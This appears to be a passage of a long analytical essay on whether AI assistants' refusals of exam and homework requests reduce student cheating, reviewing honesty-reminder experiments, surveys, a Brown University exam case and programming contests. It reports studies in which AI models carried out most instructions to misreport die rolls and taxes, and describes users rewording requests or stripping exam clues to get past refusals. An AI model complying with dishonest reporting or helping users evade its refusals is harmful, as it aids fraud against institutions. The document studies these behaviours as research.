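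A control can also do some good even when people avoid it. Blattman and colleagues cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid checkpoints. Braga and colleagues still credit the checkpoints with 17% fewer night-time accidents and 25% fewer deaths.

The share of AI tools that refuse may matter more than how easy it is to switch to another one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing doubts that underage drinkers whose usual shop stops serving them will simply buy from another nearby, because most shops don't sell to minors and the drinkers may not know which ones do. Lenient chatbots are much easier to find than lenient shops, so refusals could reduce cheating in this way only if most assistants refused.

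## Experiments on honesty reminders, warnings and cheating through a machine

A refusal usually includes a short explanation, such as the appeal to ethical rules in the Indian screenshot. If the norm claim is right, these explanations should make some people reconsider cheating, even when they could easily turn to another chatbot. Psychologists and economists have tested similar messages for years.

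In most of these experiments, people read a reminder or warning and remain free to cheat, so any fall in cheating comes from the message alone. A refusal also removes one source of help. But reminders normally come before the task, whereas a refusal reaches someone who has already asked for the answer and is probably harder to persuade.

### Moral reminders in the laboratory

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published one of the most cited experiments on dishonesty. They asked 229 people to find numbers that add up to exactly 10 in a series of grids, and promised two of them, chosen at random, $10 for each grid solved. Half kept the grids and handed in only a score, so they could exaggerate without being caught. Before starting, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read in high school.

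Among those who could cheat, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. People with no chance to cheat solved about 3.1 after either task, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating. Mazar and her colleagues argued that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes this harder. If so, a refusal that mentioned honesty could reduce cheating without threatening a penalty.

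Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students and did not reproduce the original result. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, students who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The reminder worked no better in laboratories with more religious students.

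However, the replication was a weak test of whether reminders reduce cheating, because there was hardly any cheating to reduce. Among students who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, and even that gap could be due to chance.

Asking people to promise honesty has done little better. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, asked people to sign a no-cheating declaration before a game in which they could earn more by lying. The declaration made no difference, whether it referred to ethics or to possible sanctions. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths slightly reduced dishonesty across several experiments, enough to cut a cheating rate of 30% to about 25%, but in one experiment the oath increased dishonesty.

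A reminder's wording may matter mainly because it affects whether people pay attention. In a Japanese experiment reported in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, people who read "Don't be a cheater" appeared to cheat least, but the researchers could not conclude that they cheated less than those who read "Don't cheat". The researchers suspected that the first phrase stood out because it is unusual in Japanese, and that some participants ignored the second. People could likewise start to ignore an AI assistant's refusals if they see them often.

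### Reminders and warnings in real exams

Exams offer a better test because more people cheat in them. For *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015), Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment in the final exam of a free online algorithms course for engineering students in India. The exam led to a certificate, and the top scorers got an interview for an internship at Microsoft Research India. One group saw no special message. Another had to type out a promise not to visit other websites or get help. A third had to type out a warning about the consequences of getting caught, including suspension of their course account.

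The researchers looked for cheating by checking a written answer for copying and by putting the exam questions on a decoy website that came up first if a student searched for the exact wording. In August 2014, 34% of the students with no message cheated, compared with 25% of those who made the promise and 15% of those who read the warning. Only the difference between the warning and no message was statistically significant. A smaller repeat in February 2015 gave similar results for the warning, and the promise again had no clear effect.

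Reminders also reduced cheating in two Chinese-Canadian trials, according to OISE (2023), the University of Toronto education institute where one of the lead researchers works. Li Zhao and colleagues gave more than 1,500 students different written notes at the start of real exams. Some notes covered the university's integrity policy, while others described actual cases of cheating or explained the penalties.

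Since everyone in a treated group got the message, the fall in the number of cheats is roughly comparable to an abandonment rate:

| Message | Exam | Cheated without it | Cheated with it | Fall in cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Online, August 2014 | 34% | 25% | 26% (could be chance) |
| Warning | Online, August 2014 | 34% | 15% | 56% |
| Warning | Online, February 2015 | 26% | 13% | 51% (could be chance) |
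| Integrity notes | Supervised | 68% | 55% | 19% |
| Integrity notes | Unsupervised | 52% | 24% | 54% |

In the earlier example, refusals did more good than harm if more than 6% of refused cheaters gave up. A refusal half as persuasive as the least effective notes in the table would be enough. But some of the groups were small. According to EdCentral, one of the unsupervised trials had 82 students with no note and 85 with a policy note, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. It is also hard to tell whether the appeal to integrity or the threat of punishment reduced cheating, because OISE's summary combines the different notes, and even a note about policy reminds students that the university punishes cheats.

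Other trials in real exams had worse results. In *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?*, Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky (2019) compared the multiple-choice answers of students who sat next to each other with those of students who didn't. Students copied more after signing a no-cheating declaration, and the increase came from those of below-average ability. The researchers found signs that the request had irritated students and weakened the norm against cheating, perhaps because asking everyone to promise not to cheat suggests that many people do. A polished refusal to answer exam questions could likewise give a student the impression that many others have asked.

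*Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomised trial in which honesty statements made no significant difference to exam scores. However, scores are a poor measure of cheating, because students who cheat don't always score higher. In the Indian exam, none of the copied written answers was correct. Two students asked to describe a graph algorithm, for example, submitted a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal. The students who cheated averaged 30%, compared with 40% for the honest students.

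A message may work better when it is about the person reading it. In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin sent a warning to a random half of the students they had identified as cheats in earlier online exams. Their preliminary results suggested that the warning was effective in the final exam. A refusal is personal in that it responds to what the user has just typed, but the assistant is only guessing that the user is cheating.

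Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite a survey by Rosenbaum and others of 63 studies, which concluded that a fairly constant share of people cheat regardless of circumstances, another share never cheat, and the rest respond to circumstances, especially whether anyone is watching. This supports the distinction between determined and marginal cheaters. It also suggests that even a well-worded message can influence only a limited number of people.

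### Whether warned students cheated less or hid it better

A student just warned that cheats may lose their accounts has a good reason to search on a phone instead of the laptop running the exam. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues could not detect students who used a second device, so they acknowledge that their figures are lower bounds. In the first exam, the decoy site received visits from 23 internet addresses, five of which the researchers could not match to any student. Those five may have belonged to outsiders or to students on other devices.

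Most of the students caught cheating had copied a written answer, usually from another student. Some pairs had changed a few words, apparently to avoid detection, and a warning would encourage more students to do that. So part of the fall from 34% to 15% could be due to students hiding their cheating better. That seems unlikely to explain most of the fall, since students in all three groups knew they were breaking the rules and already had some reason to hide it, but the data aren't enough to be sure.

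The same team tried the messages on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, in a survey that asked workers in India and the United States to guess what a website was about without visiting it. The warning threatened workers with loss of payment and possible blocking. As before, it roughly halved cheating, while the promise had little effect.

For a few days, the researchers also tried a version in which workers had to record themselves reading the promise aloud. Of those workers, 79% abandoned the survey, compared with 22% in the other groups, and the researchers dropped the recording because they were losing too many participants. This shows that a minor inconvenience can drive many people away, presumably including many who would never have cheated. But the workers were giving up a small paid task when many others were available, so the result is weak evidence of how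 a student who needs to pass an exam would respond.

### Warnings to people about to break the law online

Websites and search engines also warn people who seem about to do something illegal. These warnings are closer to a refusal because they appear in response to what the user has just done.

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial on an online platform. Researchers used a risk assessment to select players and sent some of them messages about grooming. The messages reduced online risks related to sexual abuse among female users. The trial aimed to prevent people from becoming victims as well as offenders, so the messages may have worked more by making potential victims careful than by deterring offenders. A platform's records also can't show whether someone continued elsewhere.

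Most of the people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, all of whom had viewed illegal images, did not remember seeing a warning online. Those who had seen one closed the page, clicked the back button or ignored it. The interviews can't show how often warnings work, because the sample would not include anyone whom a warning had stopped for good. But they show why counting people who "turned back" can mislead. Closing a page looks like giving up in the website's logs, even though these people went on to offend. Similarly, if a student closes ChatGPT after a refusal, the logs can't show whether the student gave up on cheating or found another way to do it.

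### Cheating through a machine

Cheating with a chatbot also differs from the cheating in most of these experiments because the student has a machine do it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how delegating to a machine changes people's willingness to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earned 60 cents, while honest reports would earn 35 cents on average.

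In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do so. Some of those who used the program wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. A third group turned a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second experiment, with 801 people, using the program was optional and about half of those offered it accepted. The honesty rates were much the same in both experiments:

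| Who or what made the reports | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program given a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how uncomfortable people feel about cheating. Someone who writes "report a 6" is openly giving an instruction to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports from the program and avoid thinking about the lie.

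The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have been honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. People who picked at random among the three sets of examples would have been honest a third of the time. Some participants may have moved the dial towards the middle without much thought. But many set it to full cheating, which is hard to explain by carelessness, and changing the dial's labels made little difference.

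Using a chatbot in an exam is more like setting the dial than writing the rules. A student who pastes in question 7 doesn't have to write "help me cheat", and one who tells a browser agent to finish the week's work doesn't even have to read the quiz. A refusal can make the cheating harder to ignore. Once the assistant has replied that the question seems to come from an exam, a student who still wants the answer has to lie about it or deliberately remove the clue. If people are less willing to cheat when they can't avoid acknowledging it, some will stop at that point.

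This seems to me the best argument for the norm claim from these experiments, but its obvious weakness is that the student can paste the same question into Gemini without lying. The argument also remains untested, because none of the participants who delegated their reports met a refusal and had to decide what to do next.

### When the helper can say no

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language telling a chatbot and another person how to report die rolls for them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from the chatbot than from the person. In a fourth experiment, participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically clear difference.

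The AI models followed instructions to cheat more often than the human helpers did. On the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, carried out 79%. In the tax experiment, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human helpers followed about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two experiments, even though they earned more if they obeyed.

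These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones mostly refuse open requests for misconduct more often. If people are still more reluctant to help than chatbots are, it matters where students turn after a refusal. A student refused by ChatGPT probably has a better chance of getting the answer from another chatbot than from a classmate, who may well refuse too and whose opinion the student cares about.

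People may also seek out helpers that will cheat for them. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a helper after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest helpers, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Students who tell each other which chatbots answer exam questions would be doing much the same.

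### Prohibitions addressed to the model

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse by using three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that reporting the die rolls inaccurately was dishonest, and the third forbade the model to misreport them. They placed each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions.

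The flat prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best. Of the six combinations, only this one kept GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from complying with most requests to cheat on the die rolls. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped complying whichever message it received. In the tax experiment, milder messages in the same position also produced mostly honest reports, except from Llama. Meguimtsop and Acuna had more success with system prompts in tests on research misconduct, so the best place for a message may depend on the model and the task.

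Köbis and colleagues doubt that the most effective method is practical, since a user who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to the request. But an exam organiser could put a line in each question saying that AI systems must not answer it. If a student copied the whole text or photographed the page, the line would go into the chat too, and the assistant would also learn from it that the question belongs to a restricted exam. A careful cheat would delete the line or crop it out, and students revising from the paper a year later would be wrongly refused help unless the organiser removed it first.

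### How people react when a chatbot refuses

Experiments on refusals mostly measure people's opinions of them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people imagined having a good or a bad reason for asking a chatbot a question, then rated a reply that the researchers had prepared. They preferred full help whichever reason they imagined. The reason barely affected even their ratings of how appropriately the chatbot had handled the ethics of the request.

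Among the alternatives to full help, participants most liked vague, general information with no statement that the chatbot was declining. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But it would be a poor way to discourage cheating, because a student who asks for the answer to an exam question and gets a few general remarks about the topic learns nothing about the rules and will probably just ask for more detail. A company that tunes its refusals to please users could remove the part that might signal a norm.

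Refusing doesn't seem to make users think much better of an assistant either. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes admitted it couldn't answer as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The researchers had wondered whether such admissions would make the system seem more careful, and so more believable when it did answer. People with a strong general desire for definite answers also judged the refusing systems more harshly. A candidate with ten minutes left presumably wants a definite answer badly, whatever their personality. Nahar and colleagues also cite research by Pasch, who found that users rated replies much lower when a chatbot refused on ethical grounds.

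People may come to view a refusal more favourably over time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health. On average, they rated the long-term psychological effects more favourably than the immediate ones. A student might similarly resent a refusal at first and be glad of it later. But only 13 of the chatbot users surveyed had experienced such a refusal themselves, and someone in distress is in a very different position from someone who wants an exam answer.

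*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. Both outcomes matter for the abandonment rate, but the research covered emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations and does not give the share of cheaters who stopped.

Kireyev found that 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or rephrased the request. People also often retry when nobody has refused them, because the first answer was wrong or too long. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies user messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 43% of the messages after the first in each conversation were new attempts at an earlier request. If the two classifications are roughly comparable, a refusal makes retrying more common, but much of the retrying is what chatbot users do anyway,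 not a determined effort to get past the refusal. The 58% therefore counts a little less against refusals.

None of these experiments or logs is about cheating, and none tracks what refused users do in other apps. They give reason to expect that refused users will be irritated and will often reword their requests, but they don't provide a value for q.

### Whether a chatbot has a teacher's authority

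The messages that most clearly reduced cheating came from the people who ran the exam. Unlike ChatGPT, they had set the rules, could punish students who broke them, and could give believable warnings, because an organiser who sees the answers might well notice copying.

None of the researchers compared the same words from a teacher and from a chatbot. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suggest why a chatbot's words might have less effect. They cite experiments in which people were less honest when dealing with someone through a computer than face to face, and argue that breaking a promise made on a website harms a person's self-image less than breaking one signed on paper in a classroom. Internet users are also used to clicking past rules. In one study Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite, only 5% of participants reported reading the terms of service when downloading software. A student could easily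 ignore a chatbot's remark about ethics in the same way.

There is therefore only weak evidence that an appeal to ethics alone reduces cheating, and the evidence is probably weaker still when the appeal comes from a chatbot. The evidence is much better for a specific warning with a believable penalty, but such a warning works at least partly by deterrence, which an ordinary refusal lacks. The claim about norms is most plausible for students who don't know the rules, but hardly any of these experiments tested such students, because the participants had usually just read the rules.

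A school's own tutoring app could give warnings much closer to the messages that worked. It could tell a student that the instructor has banned AI for this quiz and that the school keeps a record of requests, if both statements were true. OpenAI could truthfully add to a refusal that academic dishonesty breaks its usage policies and that users can lose access for it. But students would soon find out how often users actually lose their accounts, and those only revising from an old exam paper would receive a threat as well as a refusal.

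## What surveys, exams and contests show about who cheats with AI

The amount of cheating that refusals prevent depends on how many would-be cheaters give up when refused and how many keep trying, and nobody has measured that split directly. Surveys ask students whether they have cheated, but hardly any ask whether they would keep trying after meeting an obstacle.

### How many students admit to cheating with AI

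In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues ran the largest survey, of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public research universities. About two-thirds had used generative AI, and at least 9% of those reported cheating with it. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov said in a University of California interview that it isn't known whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

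Daily users may cheat more partly because they have more chances to. Someone who uses AI every day has about 30 times as many chances to cheat with it as someone who uses it once a month, but daily users were less than four times as likely to have cheated. Daily users still matter most when judging the effect of refusals, because they are the most likely to cheat and probably also the most likely to have a second assistant.

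The 9% figure is almost certainly too low. Chirikov's team asked about cheating indirectly to make honest answers easier, but students could report only what they recognised as cheating. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell also explain in *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026) that the question covered only submitting AI-generated content as one's own work while knowing that this might not be allowed. They argue that it missed students who used AI to answer questions with one correct answer, which make up most of the assessment in large biology courses. That could explain why only 5% of biology students reported cheating.

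Chan and Brownell also consider the data obsolete. Chatbots became able to process images partway through the survey, and models that can reason through harder problems came out after it ended. Students can now photograph a problem sheet that they would have had to type out in early 2024.

More recently, Stephen Gow, Sam Illingworth and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 32% did not use AI in their studies. Of those who did, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. And 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew they weren't permitted to. If the 67% and the 5.2% refer to the same group, about 28% fall in between and presumably use forbidden AI occasionally.

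How often people cheat isn't the same as how hard they would try, so the 28% aren't necessarily marginal cheaters, nor the 5.2% determined ones. A student who always uses AI may do so because nothing has ever stopped them, and may give up at the first refusal. Another may cheat only once a year but prepare carefully for it.

Several readers who commented on the article doubted the answers, since a student willing to break a rule may also be willing to lie in a survey. The 67% were also describing what they would do in a hypothetical case, where it is easier to be honest than under a real deadline. One commenter, apparently a lecturer, found the results believable. In their experience, most improper use of AI turned up in assignments that allowed some AI, where students had trouble telling how much was too much.

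Cheating was common before chatbots. In the American high schools that Denise Pope and Victor Lee of Stanford study, 60% to 70% of students had long reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reports that this share stayed the same or fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release. The surveys ask about specific acts, such as copying text word for word, so students don't have to decide whether they "cheated". If some students had started cheating with chatbots, the chatbots probably replaced older methods for at least some of them, since the share did not rise. Those students might respond to a refusal by going back to copying a classmate's homework. But 2023 was early, and some students may have been cheating more often, which would not change the share who cheated at least once.

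### Why they did it

De Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, surveyed 116 undergraduates from many countries, most of them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The first question asked for a situation in which the student had used AI against the course rules, so the survey can't show how common this is. Of the 116, 71% had done it in programming assignments, 29% in quizzes or short online tests and 15% in major exams. They also chose from a list of things that had made it easier or more tempting:

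| Condition | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Heavy workload or overlapping deadlines | 78% |
| Assignments completed remotely or online | 60% |
| Little oversight or checking by instructors | 37% |
| Unclear or missing rules about AI | 34% |
| Belief that nobody would detect it | 34% |
| Classmates doing the same | 30% |

Most of this evidence suggests that refusals do little to prevent cheating. One student turned to a chatbot with only four hours left to finish a Python assignment. If it had refused, the student would still have had plenty of time to find another one.

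A refusal could have more effect on the third of students who mentioned unclear rules. Only 23% of the sample said their instructors had clearly explained expectations about AI, while 53% had heard about them only in general terms and 18% had received no guidance. A message that the request might break the rules would at least give these students a reason to check, but it would not change the belief that nobody would notice.

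When asked how they felt afterwards, 36% chose indifference, 21% guilt and 18% anxiety about the consequences. An appeal to honesty is probably most likely to work on those who felt guilty. But they felt guilty after getting the answer, and might not have felt it soon enough to stop.

None of the questionnaire's 21 questions is about whether an assistant had ever refused to help. Adding one, with a follow-up about what the student did next, would take very little effort and give a rough first estimate of the abandonment rate.

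People who work with students mostly blame pressure too. Pope mentions students who can't get help with the material, have too much homework or find it pointless. Chirikov points to competition for internships and graduate school places, combined with a tool that turns an all-night assignment into half an hour's work. In The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), Love Wallace, an associate dean at Brown University who reviews misconduct allegations, described cheating as generally "a split second decision". Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics there, described students who had not studied and were panicking.

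If deans and disciplinary committees are right, most cheats are marginal. But they see only the students who got caught, and someone who panics an hour before the deadline probably hides their cheating less well than someone who planned ahead.

Students may also cheat because they overestimate how many others do. One of the software engineering students guessed that at least 80% of the class was using AI and felt stupid for holding back. In a Pew survey, 59% of American teenagers thought that cheating with AI happened regularly at their school. That can be true even if only a few students in each class cheat, but teenagers who believe it may see less reason to be honest themselves, and an AI assistant's refusal can't correct their impression of how common cheating is.

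### A take-home exam at Brown

In December 2025, a shooting at Brown University killed two students and wounded nine people. Roberto Serrano, who teaches an advanced course in mathematical economics there, gave a take-home midterm the following March to spare his students the stress of sitting in a classroom. The exam was closed-book, and the students signed an academic integrity pledge. Serrano had made the exam harder than usual, yet 40 of the 86 students got full marks and the average was 96%.

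Serrano's graders gave the questions to ChatGPT. For one problem with a short, direct proof, it produced a convoluted argument. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the same argument appeared in dozens of students' exams. ChatGPT had evidently answered many of them. Students could get its help without mentioning the exam. Some may have been refused first, but there is no record of it.

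AI was not the only source of help. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost marks on the same questions. Groups like these make refusals much less effective, because only one member needs to get an answer. If an assistant refuses 60% of requests and four friends ask independently, the chance that it refuses all four is about 13%.

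After the midterm, Serrano announced that the final would be in person. Of the 86 students, 18 dropped the course and nine more didn't turn up for the final, according to The Decoder. Gioino reports that 22 of these 27 had full marks on the midterm, which makes it possible to compare them with the rest of the class:

| Midterm mark | Students | Did not take the final |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 22 (55%) |
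| Below 100 | 46 | 5 (11%) |

The students with perfect marks were five times as likely to leave the course. If most of them had cheated, many evidently preferred giving up the course to taking the exam honestly or trying to cheat in front of an invigilator. The apparently high abandonment rate was a response to supervision, which is far harder to get round than an AI assistant's refusal. Some students may also have switched to a course with take-home exams.

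The 59 who stayed averaged 48.6 on the final, and 19 failed. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that only two students scored within 10% of their midterm mark. The best student got 95 both times. A harder exam hardly seems enough to explain a fall this large, especially given the matching proofs, even if some students also did badly because they still found it distressing to sit in a classroom on that campus.

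So a large share of this class probably cheated, even though the rule was clear and everyone had signed a pledge. But the class was unusual. In *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, Svrluga (2026) reports that enrolment was about triple the usual number, and that Serrano now wonders whether students signed up because the syllabus promised take-home exams. If so, some of them planned to cheat weeks before they saw a question.

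By contrast, at an entrance exam in Flanders for medicine, dentistry and veterinary studies, the exam commission caught only three of 6,211 registered candidates using ChatGPT, according to The Brussels Times. The three had found a loophole in computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Others may have cheated without getting caught, but a place in medical school is surely worth more than one economics grade. The contrast suggests that many people who would cheat at home don't when it becomes difficult and risky. A refusal adds difficulty but not risk, and the contrast can't show how much each of them deters cheating.

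### When students had to answer for the chatbot

*Giving University Exams in the Age of Chatbots* (Ploum, 2026) describes an exam for a course on open-source software at the École Polytechnique de Louvain in Belgium. The 60 students could use the internet and had to decide in advance whether to use chatbots. Using one after choosing not to counted as cheating. Students who chose to use chatbots had to disclose what came from them, show their prompts and point out the chatbots' errors, and they would lose more marks for a chatbot's mistake than for their own.

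Only three students chose to use a chatbot, and one of them then forgot to use it. Ploum asked 30 of the others why they had chosen not to. Some preferred to work without one or wanted to be proud of their result, and they all scored between 15 and 19 out of 20. Others used chatbots heavily in daily life but were afraid of having to justify the output or of missing a mistake. All but one of these heavy users scored between 8 and 11, the weakest results of any group.

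Ploum permitted chatbots, so these students weren't choosing whether to cheat. But the heavy users are the students one would expect to cheat with AI elsewhere, and they chose not to use it once they had to explain their answers in a conversation that lasted 26 minutes on average. In terms of the earlier model, Ploum reduced the value of the chatbot's help to them, whereas a refusal only makes the help harder to get. The third student who chose chatbots had one chatbot check another's answers, and still couldn't explain what was on the screen. Switching to another chatbot after a refusal wouldn't have helped in this exam either.

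The result may not carry over to other courses. The students knew Ploum's opinion of chatbots, and one admitted that it had influenced their choice. Ploum also suspects that the instructions were too harsh and that students were terrified of being accused of cheating. During the exam, several panicked because Google showed AI-generated answers that they could not switch off.

### What homework messages and grades add

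OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the height of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis doesn't yet establish how often these messages reflect useful practice and how often they reflect a search for quick answers. The figures show how many requests an assistant would have to judge, but not what share are cheating. They also count messages rather than students, and one student may send several messages about the same problem.

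OpenAI gives more detail about another set of conversations, in which people of all ages tested themselves. Of these, 58% included the person's own attempt and 63% involved checking an answer. Those percentages may not hold for the 460 million homework messages, because OpenAI selected these conversations for being self-tests. Homework messages also rise on Sunday evenings, but diligent students work then as well as desperate ones.

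Grades suggest that many students hand in work that AI has done. In a separate study, Chirikov examined more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* reports that the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from 2022 in courses whose writing and coding tasks AI could do, and that in-person exams did not show the same inflation. The Decoder describes a study of more than 26,000 secondary school students in central China. Six months after they began using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% and their exam marks had fallen by 20%.

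These changes are hard to explain if only 9% of AI users ever cheat. But some of the Texas instructors presumably allowed AI, and a student who learns less by relying on it hasn't necessarily broken a rule. So the grades are better evidence of how much AI-written work students submit than of how many cheat.

### Programming contests

Programming contests have clearer rules than most courses, and the platforms that host them keep every submission. On Codeforces, the largest platform, contestants work from home and have about two hours to solve around five problems. Their results change their public rating. In September 2024 its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, banned contestants from giving a problem to an AI system to get a solution. They may still use AI to translate the problem or complete small pieces of code.

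Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, surveyed 207 contestants, recruited mainly through online forums. They found that 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow whatever rules the organisers set, but only 61% trusted the organisers to enforce the rules fairly. Few of these people need a refusal to learn that using AI is against the rules, so the norm claim hardly applies to them.

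Pan and colleagues also analysed 336 Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. Codeforces removed about 2% to 3% of entrants in the two easiest divisions, 1.8% in the next division up and 0.18% in the top one. These rates didn't rise sharply after the AI ban, and in two of the divisions they fell slightly.

The fall in removals doesn't show that the ban worked, because Codeforces looks for contestants whose code matches, and a chatbot can write the same solution in many ways. If people switched from copying friends to copying chatbots, removals would fall even if cheating rose. Pan and colleagues found that after the ban, contestants submitted more solutions in Python and more of them solved problems at almost regular intervals. Both changes could be signs of AI use, though neither proves it. The ban also came within days of OpenAI announcing o1, which was much better at such problems than earlier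 models, so the records can't be used to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of better AI.

The interviews describe some determined cheaters. A moderator who reviews contests on the Chinese platform Luogu said that the team could catch 200 AI cheats in an evening and see them return the next week with new accounts. People who come back after a ban are unlikely to be put off by a refusal. Others get solutions from groups on Telegram, a messaging app, and have AI rewrite them so that the copies don't match. In one sting, moderators leaked a solution with a hidden flaw, and hundreds of submissions failed in the same way. A refusal could stop the customers only by stopping the supplier, who needs just one model that works.

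AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, had to change its rules because AI assistants changed. In its heuristic contests, where contestants keep improving an approximate solution, it used to allow AI help but not automated cycles of running and improving code. In July 2026, AtCoder noted in *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) that some ordinary chat assistants now run such cycles without being asked, so a contestant could break the rule by accident. Since 29 August, it has banned generative AI from the short contests, with a few exceptions (*Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026). A request that the rules allowed the week before the ban could be cheating a week later, and an assistant could not have known that from the problem alone.

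There seems to be no documented case of an assistant declining a contest problem because the contest was still running. When Codeforces announced its ban, one user suggested asking OpenAI to limit ChatGPT during contests. Another replied that this would only delay the trouble, because within two or three years anyone could run a good enough model at home. That prediction was fair for the easier problems, but the hardest ones still need a model too large for most home computers.

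The suggestion deserves more credit than it got. Organisers know the exact wording of each problem and when the contest ends. If they shared this, an AI company could recognise live problems, much as Chegg recognises exam questions that instructors have uploaded. However, Codeforces and AtCoder both permit translation, which requires contestants to paste in the whole problem. Blocking every request that contains a live problem would turn those honest contestants away, so the assistant would have to translate the text but decline to solve it. This would stop some people who cheat on impulse but probably none of the Telegram suppliers.

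Organisers have mostly accepted that they can't keep AI out of online contests. Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, writes that there is no way to prevent this kind of cheating completely. Pan and colleagues recommend copying online chess, partly by comparing people's online results with their supervised results. Chess is a useful comparison because its cheats use chess engines, which never refuse requests, so organisers have had to rely on detection and penalties from the start.

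Another option is to reduce the reward for winning. Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, dropped its global leaderboard after ten years, and Advent of Code (2026) has none either. Its creator, Wastl, attributes the change to stress and to people who took the competition too seriously, some of whom attacked the website. He doesn't mention AI as a reason, but the change removed the main reward for having a chatbot solve a puzzle in seconds.

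### People who cheat often send more of the requests

The UK survey counted people rather than requests to an assistant, and frequent cheats send more requests. Suppose the 5.2% who usually ignore a ban cheat on eight assignments in ten, and the 28% in between cheat on two in ten. The frequent cheats would be about one in six of those who cheat but would send about 43% of the cheating requests.

If occasional cheats gave up after 30% of refusals and frequent ones after only 2%, the abandonment rate would be about 26% counting each person once, but 18% counting each request. Both figures are well above the 6% at which refusals broke even in the earlier example. Refusals would still break even if occasional cheats gave up after only about 9% of refusals. A large group of occasional cheats can therefore justify refusals even if frequent cheats rarely give up, provided that the earlier assumptions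 about honest requests hold.

That calculation treats both groups as equally likely to be refused. Frequent cheats have had more practice at leaving out the word "exam", so many of them will never be refused. This raises the share of refused users who give up on cheating, even though the assistant prevents less cheating overall.

The occasional cheats may also be getting harder to stop. In Chirikov's 2024 survey, almost 40% of students used AI at least monthly. Gioino cites a more recent finding that 57% of American college students use it for coursework every week. The samples differ, but AI use has almost certainly risen. A student new to ChatGPT in 2024 might have taken a refusal as final, but one who uses AI every week has probably learned to ask again, and can get the answer without being any more determined to cheat.

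## What refusals cost people who break no rule

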